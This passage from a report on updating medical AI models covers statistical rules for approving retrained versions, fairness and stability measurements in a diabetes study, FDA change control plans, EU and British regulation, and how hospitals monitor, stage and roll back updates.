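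The first step of the remedy is to tell the maker only whether each update passed, but the maker's next proposal may still depend on every earlier result. Over 15 updates there are 2¹⁵ − 1, or 32,767, possible tests, and the simplest correction divides the error budget equally among them. Better methods pass an approved update's share of the budget on to later updates and account for the similarity between successive versions. The best method also uses the maker's plan for the updates, written in advance.

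All these methods kept the chance of approving any bad update at 10% or less. In a second simulation, with 800 test cases and mostly good updates, the simplest correction approved two of 15 updates on average, while the better methods approved 4.5 to 5.5. The final AUC was 0.75 with the simplest correction and 0.80 with the best method. When a strict rule rejects good updates, a crude correction can therefore be much of the reason. But a maker told only "pass" or "fail" does not learn which patients an update failed on, and an old test set may no longer represent current patients.

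Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, cap the chance of ever approving a bad version, however many updates follow. Each proposed update gets a smaller share of this error budget, with about 61% for the first, 15% for the second, 7% for the third and 0.6% for the tenth, and the shares never add up to more than the whole. Later versions therefore need more test cases to pass. This is practical for the group because it tests AI programs that analyse data, such as the results of drug studies, on simulated datasets. A hospital would have to pay experts to label more images for each update. *BRIDGE* (2026), which proposes another rule for accepting updates, mentions a cheaper approach that requests labels only for cases on which the old and new versions differ.

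### Stability and fairness

An update can leave the AUC unchanged and still alter the results of many patients. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, measured this with glucose records from 496 children and young people with type 1 diabetes. A simple model predicted which weeks would bring more than three episodes of very high blood sugar. The group divided the patients by date into six batches and compared four ways of updating the model:

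| Training data for each update | AUC | Arbitrariness | Sensitivity gap by age | Sensitivity gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All past batches | 0.64–0.65 | 0.07–0.08 | 12 points | 16 points |
| Random subset of past data | 0.64–0.65 | 0.09–0.10 | 13 points | 17 points |
| Latest batch only | 0.60–0.61 | 0.11 | 17 points | 13 points |
| No update | 0.59–0.62 | 0.10–0.11 | 16 points | 21 points |

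Arbitrariness reflects how often models trained on different random samples of the same data disagree about a patient. If 85% of such models predict a high-risk week and 15% do not, two models picked at random will agree about 75% of the time. The group counted a patient's predictions as unstable if agreement ever fell below that level.

Training on the latest batch alone gave a lower AUC and more arbitrary predictions than training on a random subset of about the same size. The amount of data therefore can't explain the difference, which probably comes from the subset's wider range of patients and dates. Bilionis and colleagues conclude that using only the latest batch consistently widened the gaps between groups. Their figures show this for age but not for sex, where that strategy had the smallest gap.

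Between 0% and 7% of predictions flipped at an update. Because this rate combines positive and negative flips, a low rate is not always good. A model that never changes, for example, has no flips.

Predictions were unstable for 16.9% of patients from lower-income households and 13.2% of those from higher-income ones. With so few patients, the gap could be due to chance, although the group saw similar patterns in several of their four datasets. When they let the model abstain on unfamiliar cases, it abstained often for 8.4% of lower-income patients and 5.3% of higher-income ones. An approval policy that relies on abstention should therefore include a check on which patients get no prediction. The model was weak and did not use images, so the study's measures are more useful than its estimates of how large these effects are in diagnosis.

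To protect every group of patients, a rule has to require evidence that an update performs acceptably in each group, not just a lack of detected harm. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) simulates an update that helps 31 groups but harms one slightly more than the rule allows, with 512 cases per group. A rule that blocked updates only when a test detected harm approved this update in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for a rule that required proof of acceptable performance in every group.

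That protection makes good updates harder to approve. If the number of cases stayed the same and the groups' results were independent, an update that was slightly better in all 32 groups would pass the stricter rule only about one time in four.

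## Legal control of updates: the United States, Europe and Britain

The approval policies in the previous section are only proposals, but the law can stop a maker from releasing an update. In the United States, a maker generally must submit a new application to the FDA before making any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which includes much retraining. Updates don't need a new application if they are covered by a predetermined change control plan, which specifies the updates and the tests they must pass, and which the FDA authorises along with the device. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022.

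FDA's current advice on writing a change control plan is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August. It replaced a December 2024 version with the same title and the same three parts. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a law firm's summary of the August version, describes essentially the same rules for testing, labelling and new applications as the earlier one. The guidance isn't binding, but a maker who uses an authorised plan has to follow that plan exactly.

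### The three parts of a plan

The **description of modifications** lists each planned change. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. Three kinds usually qualify:

- better performance from retraining on new data of the same type
- new sources of the same input, such as another make of scanner, or a limited new input such as the patient's age
- use in a particular group of patients within the population already covered

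The device must keep its intended use. The maker must also state how often it will release updates, whether they will install automatically, and whether every site will get the same version.

The **modification protocol** covers data, retraining, testing and release. Developers must not have access to the test images, which should generally come from several sites that supplied no training images. If clinicians provide the reference standard, the maker describes how those clinicians read the images and settle disagreements. FDA also asks whether errors in the reference tend to coincide with the model's errors, because this can make the worse model score higher.

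The maker states which parts of the model may change in retraining and what will trigger an update, such as a set amount of new data or detected drift. It sets the pass marks for testing in advance and compares each new version with both the original and the previous version. These comparisons guard against bio-creep, the gradual loss of accuracy over successive updates, and protect later gains, although the FDA sets no general limit on how much accuracy an update may lose. The release procedures cover installation, information for users, monitoring and rollback.

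The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, first alone and then in combination with the other changes.

### Failed tests and new applications

If an update misses its pass mark, the maker records the failure and does not release the change. Under the 2024 text, the maker may test again if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. A corrupted file might be an example. This exception needs strict limits, because every extra attempt gives a bad update another chance to pass by luck.

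A maker needs a new application for a significant change outside the plan, and usually for one that is in the plan but departs from the protocol. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a maker retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, and that difference alone requires a new application. Most changes to the plan itself also require one. Releasing an update that doesn't follow the plan can make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA may seize it or go to court.

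The labelling should state that the device has a plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. FDA also asks makers whether users can decline an update and whether the new version will reanalyse earlier patients' data, but requires neither. A tuberculosis clinic that uses a fixed score threshold would also need to know how the update has shifted the scores.

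### An X-ray model retrained on new hospitals

Another of the FDA's hypothetical devices looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays and moves likely cases up the radiologist's queue. Its plan allows the maker to raise sensitivity by retraining on new data, and to extend the device to more types of X-ray machine. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original sensitivity is 85%, the target is 90%, and the new X-rays come from ten hospitals.

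The maker trains on X-rays from six of the hospitals and keeps the other four for testing. Two radiologists label each test X-ray without seeing the model's output, and a third settles disagreements. To pass, the new version must find at least 90% of the misplaced tubes, and the plausible range for its sensitivity must lie wholly above 85%. Its specificity must also stay within two points of both earlier versions. Assuming that it meets the specificity rule, these are some possible outcomes:

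| What happens | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The new version finds 360 of 400 misplaced tubes (plausible range 86.7% to 92.6%) | The maker can release it without a new application |
| It finds 90 of 100 (82.6% to 94.5%) | It fails, and the maker does not release it |
| It finds 360 of 400, but only one radiologist labelled the X-rays | The maker probably needs a new application |
| The maker uses the same X-rays to add detection of collapsed lungs | The maker needs a new application, however accurate the new function is |

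The first two versions have the same measured sensitivity, but 100 cases are too few to show an improvement. If one tube in ten is misplaced, finding 400 cases takes about 4,000 X-rays from the four test hospitals. The maker must also show that the model works equally well on the new machines.

Fibresolve, the lung-scan model described in the first section, was updated under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device, though the update did not involve retraining on new sites. According to Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, version 2 had to stay within the ten-point limit on losses and meet the same requirements as version 1: a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. When a patient's lung capacity is missing, as it was for 29 of the 300 test patients, the software uses version 1.

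Both versions were tested on the patients from the study that supported the original authorisation. This makes the comparison direct, but testing every later version on the same patients would bring back the problem of test-set reuse. The FDA asks makers who reuse test data how they will prevent this problem.

### How many devices have plans

Published counts of AI devices with predetermined change control plans are inconsistent. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them for 28 of 168 devices from 2024, or 16.7%. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology devices with plans up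 to April 2026, including 22 from 2025.

These figures can't all be right, because the 28 devices from 2024 and 22 from 2025 add up to 50, but Dabek and colleagues found 43 over three years. Poor records are a likely reason. For 9 of the 34 radiology devices, the FDA's database and the device's own summary disagreed, and the researchers had to resolve the differences by hand. Allyn, reporting on a radiology conference in December 2025, gives an FDA figure of more than 110 devices with plans, but this probably includes devices without AI. By any of these counts, a minority of AI devices have a plan.

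The public summaries usually mention the main parts of a plan. Dabek and colleagues found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83%, arrangements for telling users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%, as reported by Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The radiology review gave the summaries an average completeness score of 5 out of 8. None described continuous performance monitoring or how much drift would trigger retraining.

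The plans themselves may contain these details even if the public documents do not, because the FDA lets makers leave out trade secrets. But a hospital that does not know the trigger cannot tell whether the maker would notice a problem like Grampian's, so it would have to ask for the information before buying.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI medical devices as high-risk if they must be assessed by an independent organisation, called a notified body, as most diagnostic software must. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the maker did not plan at the first assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the intended purpose. Retraining that the maker planned and documented from the start should therefore not need a new assessment under the Act.

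Article 15 also requires makers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in use to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A locked model that its maker retrains once a year may fall outside this wording, although the same bias can enter its labels.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. Under Article 111, the duties generally apply to high-risk systems already on the market when they begin only if the systems' design later changes significantly. This could give makers a reason to delay useful updates.

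For now, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 governs updates. It requires makers to tell their notified body about planned substantial changes to their quality system or range of devices. Makers of the highest-risk devices also need approval for any change that could affect safety or performance. The regulation has no explicit equivalent of the US plan. Some older devices can still be sold under certificates from before the regulation, but only if their design doesn't change significantly. Under EU guidance, a changed algorithm may count as a significant change, which gives makers another reason not to update an old model.

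### Britain

Great Britain did not adopt the 2017 regulation, and its Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are based on older European directives. In 2023, the British regulator, the MHRA, published five principles for change control plans jointly with the FDA and Canada's health department. A plan should be limited to specific changes, reflect the risks, be based on evidence, be transparent to users and cover the device's whole life. These principles are not law, and following them does not exempt a maker from a new assessment. Since June 2025, an amendment to the 2002 regulations has set stricter requirements for how makers monitor devices after release.

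Radiation safety rules have also required hospitals, since October 1, 2024, to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation, according to *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026). The inventory must list the company, the brand, the current version, and the years in which the hospital installed the original and current versions.

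The inventory gives only a year, which is too imprecise for investigating an error. If a hospital installs two versions in 2026, the inventory won't show which one analysed an X-ray in May. The Ohio design solves this by attaching the version to every result.

### Crop-diagnosis apps

None of these rules requires the makers of PlantVillage Nuru to test a new version before release. US law defines a medical device by its use in "man or other animals", while the European and British definitions cover only people. The AI Act does not list crop diagnosis among its high-risk uses. General laws on consumer protection and personal data may still apply, but they set no standard for diagnostic accuracy.

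An app store can send an update to thousands of farmers within days, and a version that misses brown streak could lead them to plant infected cuttings. The makers could voluntarily write a change plan. Their fixed set of 170 photographs would be a reasonable start if they added healthy leaves and photographs from other regions.

### What hospitals are asked to do

The Royal College of Radiologists asks each department to name a person responsible for monitoring. The department should regularly compare the AI's output with a reference standard, ideally pathology results or the patient's final outcome. If neither is available, it can use follow-up scans or the radiologist's report. The report is the weakest of these standards if the radiologist had seen the AI's output.

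The College also wants departments to track how often radiologists disagree with the AI, compare results between scanners, and look for repeated errors. It wants them to watch especially closely after a model update, a new scanner or a change in image-processing software.

The College's definition of a reportable incident includes events that almost caused an injury or that affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment, even if they harmed nobody. Staff should report these to the MHRA, for instance through its Yellow Card scheme, whether or not the supplier is involved.

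A department also needs to settle in advance when to stop using a model and who can make that decision. *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* recommends that a monitoring plan set thresholds for action and list the possible actions, from recalibration to permanent withdrawal. Once Article 26 of the EU's AI Act applies, a hospital with reason to think that a high-risk system endangers patients will have to suspend it and inform the maker and the authorities. If the AI has replaced one of two human readers, the hospital will also need someone who can take over the same day.

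### Running two versions side by side

A hospital can test a new version safely by running it beside the old one and showing staff only the old version's results. Suppose both versions analyse 3,000 X-rays in a month and give different yes-or-no answers on 90. An expert reads these 90 without seeing either answer and finds the new version right on 55 and the old one right on 35. The new version is correct on 20 more X-rays, a gain of 0.7 percentage points, which is slightly more than chance would readily explain.

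The hospital should count missed disease and false alarms separately, because 20 fewer false alarms may not make up for even a few more missed cancers. The expert also needs to read a random sample of the other 2,910 X-rays, because the two versions may make the same mistakes. Like any silent trial, the test cannot show how staff will respond to the new version's output.

### Staged release and rollback

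The next step is to release the update to a few hospitals before the rest. Suppose 50 hospitals each take 100 X-rays a day and it takes ten days to notice a fault. A faulty update would analyse 50,000 X-rays in that time if all 50 hospitals installed it at once, but only 2,000 if two installed it first. These two should have different scanners, or the trial may miss a fault that affects only one type.

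A small first stage can reveal crashes and large changes in the share of positive results, but not a moderate loss of sensitivity. If 1% of the 2,000 X-rays show disease, there are only 20 cases, and a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would mean missing two more of them. Staged release therefore cannot replace a larger test on stored images with known diagnoses.

To roll back to the previous version, the hospital has to restore the old threshold along with the old model, because a mismatched model and threshold could cause new errors. It then uses the version records to find patients whose images the faulty version analysed, and has staff reread those images where necessary. Labels that staff produced with the faulty version's help also need checking before they are used for training. Rollback may not be safe if the hospital has changed its scanners since the update, because the old version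 may not work well on the new images.

### The maker's own tests

Under a change control plan, the maker runs the test that decides whether an update goes ahead, and the FDA does not review the result before release. An ordinary application also relies on the maker's test results rather than an independent test, but the FDA can question those results before the update affects patients. Under a plan, the FDA reviews the methods and pass marks before the maker knows how the update will perform, which makes it harder for the maker to choose a favourable test afterwards.

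In April 2026, the FDA refused to exempt several types of radiology AI from review and suggested change control plans instead. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency reasoned that clearing one device may not show that its maker is competent in the processes needed for future ones.

A plan also offers limited protection if the original version was never shown to help patients. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports a study that found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only 3 of 1,357 authorised AI devices. Without such an evaluation, an update can pass every comparison with the original version and its benefit to patients can still be unknown.

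Problems after authorisation are not rare either. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study that linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls, about 43% of them within a year of authorisation. These figures cover AI devices in general, so they do not show whether updates made under plans are safer or less safe than other updates.

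An outside organisation could hold the test images and run the test, as the Moscow centre did, but using far more than 100 mammograms. US law may also change. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), Congress has told the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee AI devices after release, though some stakeholders think its existing powers are enough.

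### Too few labels and staff

Local monitoring requires infrastructure, expertise and funding, as the Royal College of Radiologists acknowledges, so it is a weak safeguard in hospitals that lack them. Even a well-funded department may have too few cases. If it takes 10,000 X-rays a year and 1% show the disease, it will see 100 cases, fewer than the 150 to 200 that Kelly and colleagues recommend for measuring sensitivity. If the maker releases a new version every year, each one will be replaced before the department has seen enough cases to check it.

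Hospitals can share the work of auditing AI tools. The College keeps a registry of which hospitals use which tools and encourages them to share their audit findings. Five similar hospitals with 100 cases each could together measure a tool's sensitivity reasonably well within a year, but only if they all used the same version.

### Different versions in different hospitals

Retraining on local images can give each hospital its own version of a model, so two patients with identical scans could receive different results at different hospitals. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, discuss the ethical problems that arise when a model changes over time or its copies differ between places. The FDA's guidance permits local versions if the plan explains which local conditions justify them.

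A single shared version does not guarantee equal care, however, because it may work better on one hospital's scanners or patients than on another's. Suppose these are the sensitivities at two hospitals:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared version | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Local versions, first possibility | 91% | 88% | 3 points |
| Local versions, second possibility | 97% | 83% | 14 points |

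Local retraining helps both hospitals in either case, but it makes care more equal in the first and widens the gap in the second. Rejecting the local versions to keep the gap small would leave patients at both hospitals worse off.

The stronger objection is that hospital A may have gained more because it could pay for more labels. The maker might have helped more patients by spending the same money on images from hospital B. A fairer policy would set a minimum standard for every site and direct new labelling first to sites below it.

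Local versions also have practical drawbacks. A doctor who works at two hospitals has to learn the weaknesses of two models, and a patient who moves between them may appear to get better or worse only because the version changed. Testing also requires more cases. At 150 diseased cases per version, testing 20 local versions would take 3,000 cases, while measuring the overall sensitivity of one shared version would take 150. Where the shared version still ranks patients well, adapting it with a local threshold takes less work.
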